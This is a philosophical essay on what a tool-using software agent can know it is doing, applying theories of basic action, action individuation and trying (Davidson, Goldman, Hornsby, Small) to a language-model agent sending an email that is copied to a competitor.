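# What a software agent can know it is doing: basic actions and the effects of tools

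## Background: tool calls and the several descriptions of one act

A software agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as editing files, searching the web or sending email. The model produces only text. The agent does everything else through other software, which treats some of that text as instructions and acts on them.

Philosophers of action ask which of the things a person does are basic actions, meaning things she does directly rather than by doing something else. They also ask how much of what she is doing she can know without looking. Both questions apply to a software agent that uses tools. Someone who says "I'm writing a letter" rarely needs to check first. It is less clear whether an agent that reports "I'm sending the email" needs to check, because a mail program sends the email after the model has finished producing its text.

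### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each takes, a few facts about the local machine, and the user's request. Software converts this text into tokens, which are whole numbers that index the model's vocabulary. The model then generates new tokens one at a time, which software converts back into text.

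If that text is a message for the user, the turn ends. If it contains a tool call, the harness parses the call and runs the operation. A tool call is structured text that names an operation for other software to run and gives its arguments. The harness then adds the call and the returned text, or result, to the prompt. The model runs again on the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a message for the user.

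All the information available to the model at a given moment is in this accumulated text, its context. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. The message that ends a turn is more text of the same kind. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and no step in the loop he describes checks that sentence against the file.

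Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Usually the programmer's own code runs the operation, but for a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run it. The page gives sending an email as one example of something that a model can describe but only a tool can perform. When the programmer supplies the tool, the model receives the tool's description and whatever results come back, but never the tool's code.

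Here is a short call, in the form that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lays down, with plain names in place of addresses:

```json
{
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "send_email",
  "input": {
    "to": "client",
    "cc": "colleague 1, colleague 2, ... colleague 10",
    "subject": "New delivery date",
    "body": "The parts will now arrive on 14 March."
  }
}
```

The harness runs the mail tool and puts a result like this one into the context:

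```json
{
  "tool_use_id": "call_01",
  "content": "Message queued."
}
```

The shared identifier links the result to its call. A result can also carry an error flag, with a message explaining, for example, that a service is unavailable. Content is optional, so a result may have none. In the example, the model receives only two words about what happened after it emitted the call.

The documentation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, advises programmers to return a failure as a tool result when the model could recover from it, for example by correcting a bad argument. Certain other errors stop at the client program and never reach the model.

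### An email with ten people on copy

Suppose a supplier's agent emits the call above. Its task is to tell a client about a new delivery date and to keep ten colleagues informed. The address list is out of date, and the tenth address belongs to a man who now works for a competitor. He still gets mail at that address and will read this message.

Resnick (2008) explains in *Internet Message Format*, the technical standard for email messages, that "cc" stands for "carbon copy", a copy made on a typewriter with carbon paper. The "to" field holds the primary recipients, and the "cc" field holds others who are to receive the message, though its content may not be directed at them. The agent's email closely resembles one of the best-known examples in the philosophy of action, which involves real carbon copies. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's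 *Action*, imagined himself pressing hard on a page in the hope of producing ten legible copies, with no confidence that he was succeeding.

What is the agent doing? Several answers are true at once, provided that things go as they usually do.

| Description | What makes it true |
|---|---|
| Emitting a string | The model generates this text |
| Calling the mail tool | The text has the form that the harness treats as a call to that tool |
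| Sending an email | The mail program passes a message on for delivery |
| Copying in ten people | The message goes out to the ten addresses in the "cc" field |
| Informing them of the new date | The people at those addresses read it |
| Alerting an outsider | One of the readers now works for a competitor |

Each of these is a description of an action, meaning one of the several true ways of saying what an agent did. The descriptions from the third row down involve a tool-mediated effect, which is a change outside the model that happens because other software carried out a tool call. Descriptions further down the table also depend on more of the world outside the model. Emitting the string requires only that the model run, while informing ten people also requires a working mail system and ten people who open their mail.

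The word "by" connects the rows. The agent informs its colleagues by copying them in, copies them in by sending an email with their addresses on it, and sends the email by calling the mail tool.

### One act or six?

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe started the modern discussion of how to count such actions. *Actions and Other Events* (Pfeifer, 1989) recounts her example of a man who moves his arm, works a pump, refills a house's water supply and so poisons the people inside. Anscombe held that he performs one action, not four. Moving his arm with his fingers round the pump handle is, in the circumstances, operating the pump, and in the wider circumstances it is poisoning the household.

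Davidson took the same view of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is at home. On Davidson's account, these four phrases describe one event, and the agent's email is likewise one action under six descriptions.

Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way a speaker can expand the description of an act to include its consequences, or narrow it to the smallest thing the agent did. If the man flipped the switch and this frightened the prowler, then the man frightened the prowler. The expansion has to start from an action, however, and on Davidson's view an event is an action only if the agent did something intentionally in it. If a fault in the mail program had sent the message without a call from the agent, the competitor would still have learned the delivery date, but the agent would not have alerted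 him.

The man turned on the light intentionally but did not alert the prowler intentionally, although for Davidson these are the same event. The event is therefore "intentional under a description", meaning that whether the word "intentionally" applies depends on how the event is described. As with "believes", replacing one description with another of the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one. *Anomalousness in Action* (Hornsby 1999) gives a starker example, in which Peter intentionally lights a wick that is the fuse of a bomb but does not intentionally light the fuse of a bomb.

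The agent copied in ten people because they needed the date, but it had no such reason for alerting a competitor. If a model can have intentions at all, the act is intentional under the fourth description and unintentional under the sixth.

Alvin Goldman rejected the counting. On his theory, which Pfeifer sets out in detail, a particular act is an agent's exemplifying a property at a time. Writing [x, P, t] for the act in which agent x exemplifies property P at time t, he holds that

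[x, P, t] = [y, Q, t′] if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′.

Emitting a string and sending an email are different properties, since a model can emit a string without sending an email. They are therefore different acts, and the agent performs at least six acts.

One of Goldman's arguments relies on the word "by". The man turns on the light by flipping the switch. Nobody would say that he flips the switch by turning on the light, or that he turns on the light by turning on the light. But if A is identical to B, then B is identical to A, and everything is identical to itself. It seems to follow that when someone does one thing by doing another, the two cannot be the same act.

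Another argument concerns time. Donald shoots Alvin at noon and Alvin dies at midnight. The death comes twelve hours after the shooting, but it sounds false to say that it comes twelve hours after the killing. The email raises the same difficulty. A colleague who is away until Monday learns the date three days after the agent emitted its string, but it sounds false to say that she learns it three days after the agent informed her.

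Goldman still owed an account of what holds the acts together, and he offered a relation he called generation. It comes in four kinds, and the email can illustrate them all:

- **Causal generation.** One act has an effect, and bringing about that effect is the further act. Calling the tool causes a message to leave, so the agent has sent an email.
- **Conventional generation.** A rule makes one act count as another, as an arm out of a car window counts as a signal for a turn. Text in a certain format counts as a call to the mail tool.
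- **Simple generation.** The circumstances do the work, with no rule and no further effect. If a rival supplier has not yet written to the client, then in sending the email the agent has also got in first.
- **Augmentation generation.** The further act is the original one more fully described. Sending an email with ten people on copy stands in this relation to sending an email.

Goldman drew such cases as trees in which each node is an act and each line shows that one act generates another. The tree for the email forks near the top. The agent both informs nine colleagues and alerts the outsider by copying in ten people, but it does not alert the outsider by informing the colleagues.

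Both views face objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on Goldman's criterion, a man who pumps water at noon while smiling has done three pumpings, because pumping, pumping at noon and pumping while smiling are three properties. Anscombe complained that this is like treating the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* as two men. Pfeifer, who sides with Davidson, adds that Goldman's definition of causal generation counts against Goldman's own view. Under that definition, the killing consists in Donald's causing the death. But pulling the trigger already caused the death, so it is hard to see what would make the killing a second act.

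The one-act view also has a problem. If moving his hands is the same act as poisoning the household, then substitution turns the true sentence "he moved his hands before he poisoned them" into the absurd "he moved his hands before he moved his hands". Defenders of the view can reply that "before" and "cause" are sensitive to wording, as "intentionally" is. Or they can say that the sentence is merely odd, just as "he married his widow" is odd but true of many men.

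An inquiry into what an agent knows can leave this dispute open. Davidson speaks of one action under several descriptions, while Hornsby prefers to speak of several things that a person did. She finds "little to choose" between the two ways of talking if both make the same discriminations. She still holds that there is one action, but questions about what an agent knows can also be put in Goldman's terms. A follower of Davidson asks whether the agent knows that its act is a sending of an email, and a follower of Goldman asks whether the agent knows that it is performing an act of sending. Both answers depend on whether a message went out and on the agent's grounds for thinking so.

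On Davidson's view, emitting the string and informing ten people are the same act, but an agent could know that it is emitting a string without knowing that it is informing anyone. Knowledge, like intention, depends on how a thing is described. For example, a reader can know that Dickens wrote *David Copperfield* without knowing that he wrote *Bleak House*, although one man wrote both. The agent needs separate grounds for each description, whether there is one act or several.

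### Steps of a longer task

The rows of the table are easy to confuse with the steps of a job, which are phases of one long activity and come one after another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates such steps with a cook making an omelette, who checks which ingredients she needs, buys the milk, melts the butter and breaks the eggs. The agent's work is likely to have phases too, such as looking up the client in an address book, reading the earlier correspondence, sending the email and then changing the date in a shared calendar.

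The words "and then" give a rough test of whether an agent did one thing after another or did one by doing the other. The agent read the correspondence and then sent the email, but it sent the email by calling the mail tool, so it would be wrong to say that it called the tool and then sent the email. Goldman built this into his theory. When one act generates another, neither is subsequent to the other, so it is incorrect to say that the man flipped the switch and later turned on the light. "By" can also connect a whole task to its steps, as when a cook makes an omelette by breaking the eggs, melting the butter and so on, but it does not connect breaking the eggs to melting the butter.

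In the example, copying in ten people is one call with ten addresses in a field, though the description could suggest ten separate jobs. An agent that sent the message to each colleague separately would make ten calls and get ten results, and each call would have its own set of descriptions, from outputting a string to informing a reader.

The agent receives results between steps, so when the model emits the mail call, its context already contains the address book entry and the old correspondence. The agent may know a good deal about the client from these, but it does not yet have the result of the mail call, which is the result that matters to whether it knows it is sending an email.

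### Three ways of knowing what is going on

Philosophers separate several routes by which a person can come to know that something is happening.

*Knowledge by observation* depends on perceiving the thing known. A student has to look at the board to find out what a lecturer is writing on it.

*Knowledge by inference* is knowledge gained by drawing a conclusion from evidence. For example, someone who finds a wet umbrella in the hall concludes that it is raining without seeing the rain.

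*Knowledge without observation*, as it applies to action, is knowledge of what one is doing that does not depend on perceiving the action or inferring it from evidence. For example, a lecturer can know what she is writing without looking at the board. Anscombe, who introduced the idea, thought that people ordinarily know their own intentional actions this way. They also know the position of their limbs without observation, so the category is wider than action. It has proved hard to say what such knowledge consists in, except that it is not inferred.

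The lecturer faces a milder form of the difficulty raised by the agent's email. She knows without looking that she is writing the word "therefore", but she may not know without looking that she is writing it legibly, because the pen may have run dry. The more a description of her act includes its effects in the world, the more could have gone wrong without her noticing.

An agent has rough counterparts for two of these routes. Reading a returned result is the closest it comes to looking. It can also infer that a tool has probably worked on this call because it worked on the last forty. It is doubtful whether the agent has a counterpart for the third route, so we have to ask, for each row of the table, whether the agent can know without a returned result that it is doing what the row describes.

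"Know" and "try" are used here primarily in a functional sense. An agent knows something if it reliably has the information and can use it in what it does and reports next. It tries to do something if its output is directed at that end. Philosophers dispute whether either word literally applies to a language model.

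## Finding the act an agent does not do by doing something else

The series of acts from informing ten colleagues down to calling the mail tool must end in a basic action, one the agent does not do by doing something else, because an agent that could do each thing only by doing another could never start. The standard human example is raising an arm. The obvious counterpart for a software agent is the tool call, though a call consists of smaller pieces and often belongs to a larger routine. Philosophers disagree about where the series ends even for people.

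### Danto's basic actions and Davidson's bodily movements

The American philosopher Arthur Danto introduced the term "basic action" in the 1960s. Someone who moves a stone pushes against it, and the push causes the stone to move, but she ordinarily does nothing else to make her arm move. Kelley explains in *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action* (2022) that, in Danto's early papers, an action is nonbasic if and only if a different action causes it.

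*Agency* (Davidson, 1971) argued that this definition puts the causal link in the wrong place. Suppose a queen kills a king by pouring poison in his ear. The movement of her hand causes the king's death. If it also caused her act of killing him, she would have caused herself to kill the king and would still have had something to do after pouring the poison. But she has nothing left to do, because the poison does the rest. Davidson concluded that the killing is the movement of her hand, described in terms of its result.

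Davidson called the things we do without doing something else "primitive actions", and held that they are all bodily movements. He thought every other description of an action redescribes one of these movements, and so concluded: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." He later added a note calling the sentence misleading out of context, since moving the earth sounds like more than moving one's body. The sentence also depends on counting a bodily movement and, for example, a killing done by making that movement as one action. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and Their Actions*, deny that doing one thing by doing another is typically a single action. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, objects instead that a paralysed patient cannot move even her body, so strictly we never do more than try.

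Davidson used "bodily movement" broadly enough to include standing still and, with some hesitation, mental acts such as deciding and computing. A model has no body, so the closest counterpart of his slogan is that a software agent never does more than output text, and the rest is up to other software.

### Two senses of "more basic"

Hornsby's *Actions* (1980) separates two senses in which one thing a person does can be more basic than another. One thing is *causally* more basic if it comes earlier in the chain of causes. Contracting the muscles is causally more basic than clenching the fist, because the muscles contract before the hand closes. One thing is *teleologically* more basic if the person does it as a means to the other. If a doctor asks a patient to tense her forearm muscles, she may do so by clenching her fist. Clenching the fist is then teleologically more basic, although the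 muscles contract first.

In *Action and Aberration*, Hornsby adds that "basic" applies to a thing someone did, not to the event of her doing it. We can therefore look for an agent's basic act without first deciding whether sending its email was one act or six. The teleological sense is more useful here, because an agent that says "I'm sending the email" is reporting what it has set out to do.

### Why some know-how must be directly usable

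Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, gives an argument that there must be basic actions in the teleological sense. His example is a Gibson, a cocktail that one makes by mixing a Martini and adding an onion. The argument runs as follows:

1. People reason about means in order to act, so their reasoning has to end in knowledge that they can put into practice. Small calls such knowledge "practicable".
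2. Knowing that one can make a Gibson by mixing a Martini is practicable only for someone who has practicable knowledge of how to mix a Martini. In general, knowing that one can do C by doing B is practicable only if one has practicable knowledge of how to do B.
3. The knowledge of how to do B may have the same form, "I can do B by doing A". In that case it is practicable only if the knowledge of how to do A is.
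4. Adding more links does not help, even if there are infinitely many. Each link is usable only on the condition that the next one is.
5. Some knowledge must therefore be directly practicable. A basic action is the exercise of such knowledge.

The supplier's agent might know office procedure perfectly, including that one keeps colleagues informed by copying them in, and that one copies them in by filling the "cc" field of a call. This knowledge would be useless if the agent could not write a call.

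The argument shows that some action is basic, but not which one. It also leaves open whether a basic action has parts. Danto remarked that basic actions are "specified by logical erasure", meaning that we pick them out only by what they lack.

### Bodily movements or practised skills

Danto and Davidson thought that only bodily movements are basic. Hornsby, Kieran Setiya and others count the exercise of skills as basic too. In Setiya's example, quoted by Small, a beginner at the piano plays C sharp by moving her fingers in a certain way. With practice, playing C sharp becomes something she can simply do, and she may no longer know how her fingers are moving.

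Davidson considered a similar difficulty about tying shoelaces. Most people cannot describe how their fingers move without mentioning the laces, and cannot make the same movements without laces. He replied that people can always describe what they do as moving their bodies in just the way required to tie their shoelaces. This description may be enough to identify the event that causes the laces to end up tied. But nobody could learn to tie laces from it, so it does not express knowledge that people use when they tie them.

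Hornsby's *Knowledge and Abilities in Action* judges whether an act is basic by the knowledge the agent uses in doing it, rather than all the knowledge she has. A dancer may remember every motion in a routine without drawing on that memory while dancing. English speakers pronounce the "s" in "dogs" and "cats" differently, but very few are aware of it, and they don't say either word by deciding on each sound. Breaking an act into smaller parts therefore does not always lead to something more basic in the teleological sense.

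### Tokens, strings and calls

For each token of its output, a model computes a probability for every item in its vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one. The agent does not produce a token by producing a smaller piece of output, so the single token comes first in the causal order among its outputs.

Emitting a token has a weaker claim to be basic in the teleological order. Token boundaries often fall in the middle of a word or a name. The agent has a reason to write "14 March", since that is the delivery date, but no reason to split the date at the token boundaries. It emits the tokens by writing the date, much as the patient tenses her muscles by clenching her fist. Sampling also makes it harder to treat each token as something the agent sets out to produce. If "delivery" and "shipping" are both likely in the subject line, a random draw may determine which one appears. But when a user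 asks for a yes or a no, one token may be the whole answer, and emitting it can then be basic.

The whole string has a different advantage because it is complete before any other software acts on it. The agent calls the tool by emitting the string, but if the harness were switched off, the agent could emit the same string without calling any tool.

Whether writing the string is more basic than calling the tool, in the teleological sense, depends on how the agent produces the string. If the instructions describe an unfamiliar format and the model has to work out what to write, it uses knowledge of the form "I can call the tool by writing this", and writing the string is more basic. A model trained for a long time on a single format may, like the practised pianist, no longer use any such rule. If so, calling the tool is basic for that model, and the call consists in writing the string. Small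 reports wide agreement that basic know-how can differ between agents and change over time, so software agents need not all have the same basic act.

An act can be basic in the teleological sense and still depend on its surroundings, provided that the agent does not have to do something else as a means to it. So a call can be basic even though it needs a harness to read it. Walking also needs a floor. On Leiter Reports (2011), a philosophy blog, a critic of the view that actions are bodily movements plus their effects points out that people can run or walk only on a surface, in a world that also acts on them.

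One correct call is also poor evidence that an agent knows how to make calls. Hornsby imagines two people typing "Afghanistan". Jo has typed it a few hundred times and does it impeccably, but has not learned where most of the letters are on the keyboard. Kim can type, and is typing the word for the first time. An observer may see no difference between them, but only Kim knows how to type. Similarly, one model might reproduce a mail call it has memorised, while another writes the same call using an ability that extends to tools it has not encountered before. A tester would need to vary the tools and the arguments to tell the two models apart.

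### Practised routines

"Edit the file" can describe one call or several. If the harness has an editing tool, one call may be enough. Otherwise the agent may read the file, write a changed version and run a test. Should a practised routine of several calls count as basic?

Hornsby's *Basic Activity* offers a case for treating a routine of several calls as basic. When Jones butters toast, an observer could divide what he does into movements of the knife along the toast and back to the butter, but Jones does not intentionally do first one of these things and then another. He exercises his skill in buttering toast. Hornsby also notes that people learn things as they act, and set out for a place trusting that they will find the next step on the way. So a routine can be basic even if a result arrives between two of its calls.

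Unlike Jones, an agent that edits a file often selects each call as a separate means, and may write out a plan such as "read the file first, then change the date". In Hornsby's terms, the calls are then "compositionally" more basic, as breaking the eggs and whisking them are when someone makes an omelette. The agent edits the file by reading, writing and testing it, and has to know how to do each.

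### Calls that the harness forces

A programmer can also limit the model's choice by requiring it to call a tool, or one particular tool. The software may do this with a prefill, which is text that someone else puts at the start of the model's turn as if the model had written it. It may also constrain the format by ruling out, at each step, every token that would break the required pattern, so that the sampling step picks from the tokens that remain.

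Davidson distinguishes two ways of spilling coffee. If I tip out my cup believing it holds tea, spilling the coffee is my action, although I did not intend to spill coffee. If you jiggle my hand and the coffee spills, spilling it is not my action. Where the format allows only one token, the software determines the output and the model's probabilities make no difference, so that token resembles the coffee that spills when someone jiggles my hand. Where the format allows many tokens, the model contributes much as usual, like a clerk filling in the blanks of a printed form.

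When a programmer forces a call to the mail tool, the software may supply the tool's name and the punctuation, while the model supplies the addresses, the subject and the date. The agent then decides what to tell the client, but not whether to call the tool. If the forced tool takes no arguments, the software may supply every character, in which case the call contains no act by the agent.

Forcing a tool call can also hide what the model would otherwise have done. Suppose the model would most likely have asked the user whether the address list was current, but the harness allowed only a mail call. Someone reading the log later would see a well-formed call and could easily mistake it for a decision to send.

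### The argument that no act is basic

The philosopher Michael Thompson holds that every act in the series of means is itself done by doing something else. Small and Hornsby both discuss his example of a man who pushes a stone along a path from α to ω, passing the midpoint, β. If someone saw only the first half and asked why he was pushing the stone to β, he could answer, "Because I'm pushing it to ω." So pushing it to β seems to be an intentional action done for the sake of the whole. The same reasoning applies to the point halfway to β, and so on without end.

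Thompson conjectures that every intentional act of moving something has an initial segment that is also an intentional act of moving something. Small extends the argument to a man who waits for a bus from noon until 12:07. By 12:02 he has waited two minutes, and he did so because he was waiting for the bus. If all intentional actions are like this, people do everything by doing something else, and no action is basic.

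Douglas Lavin extends the argument into an objection to the idea of an action that has no means and ends within it. If raising my arm had no such structure for me, I would start it and something else would finish it. Lavin compares this with Marx's picture of someone who does not work himself but has ideas that other people carry out on the factory floor.

Setiya replies that the man does not care whether the stone passes through β, so reaching β is only a foreseen consequence of what he intends. Hornsby says that Thompson has mistaken stretches of an activity for separate actions. The man may not know where a given point δ on the path is, and if someone told him to stop there, he would first have to find out. He did not need this knowledge to push the stone to ω, so he did not intentionally push it to δ.

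Small takes no side on whether such replies succeed, but he doubts that indifference is the whole answer. A man who does not care about β could have moved the stone slightly to the left of it, but a man who is waiting has no similar way to avoid waiting until 12:02.

### Does the argument apply to tokens?

Unlike a path, which can be halved forever, a model's output can be divided only down to a single token. A call of sixty tokens has an initial segment of thirty, another of fifteen, and eventually one of a single token. Thompson concedes that actions seem to run out of intentional parts at about the level of writing the letter "a", and relies on the continuity of movement, which the model's output lacks, to divide them further.

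A defender of Thompson could argue from the time an output takes rather than from the output itself. Small thinks the argument really rests on time, and so covers anything a person can be in the middle of doing. Computing a token takes time because the calculation passes through the network's layers in order. But it is hard to see the computation in the first ten layers as something the agent does in order to produce the token. It is more like the nerve impulses that precede an arm movement.

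So the regress stops, but it does not follow that the agent emits the first token, or the first thirty, as a separate intentional act. Hornsby's point about δ applies here too. An agent told to stop after exactly thirty-seven tokens would have to work out where that was, but it does not need to know this to write the call.

Lavin's complaint still applies once the regress ends, because we can ask whether the agent carries out its basic act or merely starts it. Small says that an action must be both "from" the agent and "for" her, meaning that she must be its source and must relate to it as the one doing it, not as a spectator. Someone who slams her hand on a table and accidentally topples a row of dominoes is the source of their fall, but she watches it as a spectator. Small argues that many accounts of skill make basic actions too much like the fall of the dominoes. On these accounts, the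 agent intends to tie her shoelaces, and then her fingers tie them by themselves.

Small answers that basic actions do have an inner structure of means and ends, of a special kind. To make a cheese and pickle sandwich, one butters the bread, cuts the cheese and spreads the pickle. Each of these steps makes sense apart from the sandwich, and a person can learn it separately. Small calls this an *analytic* unity of acts. A short parallel turn on skis also has steps, including what a German ski manual calls an "explosive extension of the legs", but nobody can fully understand the extension without understanding the turn it belongs to. Small calls this a *constitutive* unity, a phrase he takes from Andrea Kern. A beginner puts the turn together from steps he already understands, while an expert understands each step as part of the turn.

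The expert can still control the parts deliberately. She can exaggerate the swing of her legs to teach a friend, or press on the wrong ski to fall and let him win a race. Small treats the difference between the two kinds of unity as a matter of degree.

This account fits a tool call quite well. Like the parts of the turn, a call's closing brace or the name of its "cc" field has a role only within the whole. Reading a file is more like buttering bread, because an agent reads files for many purposes. On Small's distinction, then, the basic act is more plausibly the single call than the routine of several calls, and the tokens can be parts of that act without being basic acts themselves.

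A model can also write a faulty call on request to show a programmer what a missing brace does. This is some evidence that the model understands the parts of a call, although it may use one ability to explain calls and another to make them.

The way a model generates text also partly answers Lavin's complaint. The model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, rather than starting a call and leaving it to run. It cannot change an address it has already written, but it can still choose the subject and date that follow. The picture of an agent that starts something and leaves the rest to others fits what happens after the call much better.

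### When a tool does part of the work

Hornsby distinguishes mediate from non-mediate action in such cases, a distinction Ma (2021) examines in *Agency in Compound Action*. A person who squashes tin cans by stamping on them acts *non-mediately*, or immediately. She does all the causal work herself, and the cans' being squashed is not a separate event from her squashing them. If she pulls a lever and a machine squashes the cans, she acts *mediately*, because the machine does some of the causal work. Closing a door by pushing it and closing it with a remote control differ in the same way.

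By this standard, the agent sends its email mediately, since the mail program carries out most of the process. Ma would probably disagree. He argues that printing a document is non-mediate, even though a printer carries out much of the process, because nobody can print without one. On his view, an instrument is a means only if there is another way to do the thing. A model can multiply two numbers in its own text or call a calculator, so it would be multiplying mediately if it used the calculator. But it cannot send an email without mail software, so it would be sending the email non-mediately.

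Ma's test depends on which verbs a language has. He accepts that if English gained the verb "smuash" for squashing cans by machine, smuashing would be non-mediate. But the new verb would not change how much of the work the machine does or how it might break down. Hornsby's question about who does the causal work is therefore the better guide for judging what an agent can claim before a result returns.

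Some tools seem to extend the agent herself. The critic on Leiter Reports holds that hammering and skiing are extended bodily movements, and that a carpenter does not merely cause her hammer to move. Ma cites Daniel Dennett's description of laboratory workers who handle dangerous materials with mechanical arms and can feel how heavy and slippery the containers are. He contrasts such devices with automatic machines such as ovens, which run by themselves once someone starts them.

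The mail tool is like the oven, because the model has finished its text by the time the tool runs and receives nothing more until the result comes back. An agent that moves a pointer on a screen and gets a new image after every step is more like the worker with mechanical arms, although it also has to wait between steps.

Work that a machine finishes can still be part of what the agent is doing. Someone who has put the kettle on is making tea while the water heats. Similarly, "I'm sending the email" can be true after the model has emitted its last token, but by then it is true largely because of what the mail program is doing.

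### When the tool is another agent

Some calls pass a task to a sub-agent, which has its own model and tools. Suppose the supplier's main agent sends a sub-agent the request "Let everyone know about the new date." The sub-agent chooses email, writes the message and picks the ten addresses. This raises the question of who informed the colleagues.

In a note to *Agency*, Davidson imagines that Jones intentionally causes Smith to intentionally shoot Clifford dead. Jones certainly did not shoot Clifford, but people may or may not be willing to say that Jones killed him. Whether we can attribute an act to someone who caused another to do it therefore depends on the verb we use. The main agent caused the colleagues to be informed, and perhaps it informed them, but it did not write the email. Kelley explains this limit by arguing that an action of mine has to involve me as its subject, so your laughter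 cannot be my action however much control I have over it.

How much thinking the sub-agent does also matters. Ma compares a proxy who follows instructions step by step with one who works out how to reach the goal and so exercises more agency of her own. If the main agent supplied the exact text and all ten addresses, the sub-agent was nearly an ordinary mail tool. But if the main agent supplied only the goal, the sub-agent made the choice that alerted the competitor.

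It makes little difference whether both agents run on the same model. If the sub-agent works in its own context, the main agent receives only what the sub-agent sends back. That may not include the address list, so sharing a model would give the main agent no more access to the mistake.

We could also treat the two programs as one agent. Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, argues that social groups can be genuine agents because actions do not consist of bodily movements. On that view, the two programs together might have informed the colleagues. But the main agent's own report would still need support from what that agent has in its context.

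### Is a tool call the agent's only basic act?

The premise that a software agent's only basic act is a tool call is too strong, because an agent also writes replies to its user, and these are not calls. The premise is more plausible if it is limited to how the agent affects the world beyond the conversation. If so, the agent brings about every effect it has through a tool by making a call, and its grounds for reporting the call are not enough by themselves to report the effect.

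Even if the premise counted only emitting tokens as a basic action, the agent would have done just as much. Davidson insists that people build dams and murder one another even though they only ever move their bodies. Likewise, a company could not excuse its agent's leak to a competitor by saying the agent only emitted tokens. The narrower premise would leave out the agent's reasons, though, because the agent has a reason for the date and the addresses but seldom for an individual token.

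If we widen the premise to include skills, "editing the file" might be basic for a practised agent. But then a basic act could fail even if the agent did its part properly. Small mentions a skier who turns correctly but crashes because a ski falls off. Similarly, an agent could write a correct edit that fails to save to disk, so it could not conclude that the file had changed just because editing was basic for it.

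Calling an act basic, then, does not settle what the agent knows about it. The single call still has an advantage over the wider and narrower candidates, because it includes everything the model contributes to the request and nothing that other software does afterwards. Once the call is complete, the message to the competitor will go out unless other software stops it or the agent makes another call.

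## Separating trying from bringing about

Even a complete and correct call can fail to send an email, because the harness may crash before it reads the call or the mail server may be down. The agent has still done something towards sending the email, which we ordinarily call "trying". If agents try to do everything they do intentionally, then an agent not yet entitled to claim "I'm sending the email" could still say "I'm trying to send it".

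### The doubtful onlooker

Suppose an engineer is reading the agent's log and has heard that the mail server is down. When the call to send an email appears, she tells a colleague, "It's trying to send an email." But the server came back a minute earlier, and the email goes out normally.

The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy used onlookers like this engineer to argue that every intentional action involves trying, and Hornsby argued for the same conclusion. Ludwig, in *Let me go and try*, discusses the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

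1. Someone does something intentionally, and nothing stands in her way.
2. An onlooker has reason to think that she may fail. He can truly say that she is at least trying.
3. The onlooker's doubt is a fact about him and changes nothing in her. So she was trying, and would have been trying if nobody had doubted her.
4. An onlooker could have a doubt like this about any intentional action, because no action is certain to succeed.
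5. Every intentional action therefore involves trying.

*Are you trying?* (2016), a post on a philosophy blog, quotes O'Shaughnessy's defence of the fourth step, that no situation "bears a charmed life". It also recounts an example of Danto's that makes the third step more plausible. If I dial Jones's number and fail to reach him, I say that I will try again, meaning that I will dial the number again. When I get through, I have done only what I did the first time. So if the failed call was a try, the successful one was too.

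### Does "try" imply difficulty?

Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that when he raises his arm he does not usually try to raise it. We say that someone tries to raise an arm when it is numb or when another person is holding it down. Some philosophers conclude that trying requires doubt or difficulty. If they are right, an agent whose mail tool always works does not try to send its emails.

The usual reply draws on Paul Grice's account of conversation. Speakers expect one another to give as much information as the occasion calls for. If the engineer had known that the server was working, "it's trying to send an email" would have misled her colleague, because she could have said that it was sending one. But a misleading sentence can be true. O'Shaughnessy's example was "the president is sober this morning", which sounds scandalous but can be true even if the president is sober every morning.

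*Are you trying?* questions the comparison. The sentence about the president sounds odd because it suggests that he is drunk on other mornings. "He tried to toast his bagel" also sounds odd, but nobody would be shocked to learn that he toasts it without trying on other mornings. So the two sentences seem to be odd for different reasons.

In *Trying without fail*, Holguín and Lederman (2022) argue that trying does not always take effort. Someone who can raise her arm effortlessly often knows that if she tried to raise it she would succeed, whether or not she put any effort into it. She could not know this if trying always took effort. They accept that "try" sometimes means "try hard", as in "I can beat him without even trying", but they think it also has a more permissive use.

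Ludwig is nearly satisfied with Grice's reply, but one case still bothers him. Suppose he decides to stay in bed for an extra half hour on a Saturday, and a friend wrongly believes that he has a compulsion to get up and work. She says, "He's trying to lie in bed for an extra half hour." Nobody could blame her for saying so, but Ludwig finds it very strange to suppose that she is right. This casts doubt on the second step, since an onlooker can speak reasonably without speaking truly. Ludwig suggests that "try" may have a stricter and a looser use, and thinks that our understanding of action does not depend on which one ordinary speakers use.

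That seems right, and the looser use is enough for judging an agent's claims. But even on that use, it is probably too strong to conclude that *every* intentional action involves trying. Holguín and Lederman discuss a runner who runs a marathon knowing it will destroy his shoes, which are a family heirloom. Plausibly he destroys them intentionally, but he does not try to destroy them. Similarly, an agent that copies ten people on an email may have the information that it is adding to ten crowded inboxes, but it is not trying to crowd them. The claim is safer if we limit it to what an agent does as an end or as a means to one.

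### Landry's patient

The onlooker's argument leaves open what trying is. Ruben's *The Physical Action Theory of Trying* describes two main options. Trying may be something inside the agent that comes before any movement, such as an act of will. Or it may be the physical action she takes, so that trying to open a door is turning the handle.

Cases in which someone tries and nothing moves seem to favour the first option. The most famous is in James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which quotes a report on a patient of the French physician Landry who could move his limbs but had no feeling in them. With his eyes open he could touch his thumb to each of his fingers, but with his eyes closed he found the right finger only by chance. If the doctor prevented a movement he meant to make with his eyes closed, he did not notice and supposed that the limb had reached the position he intended.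 James also quotes a report of a boy with almost no sensation who believed that he was opening and shutting his hand while someone held his fingers still.

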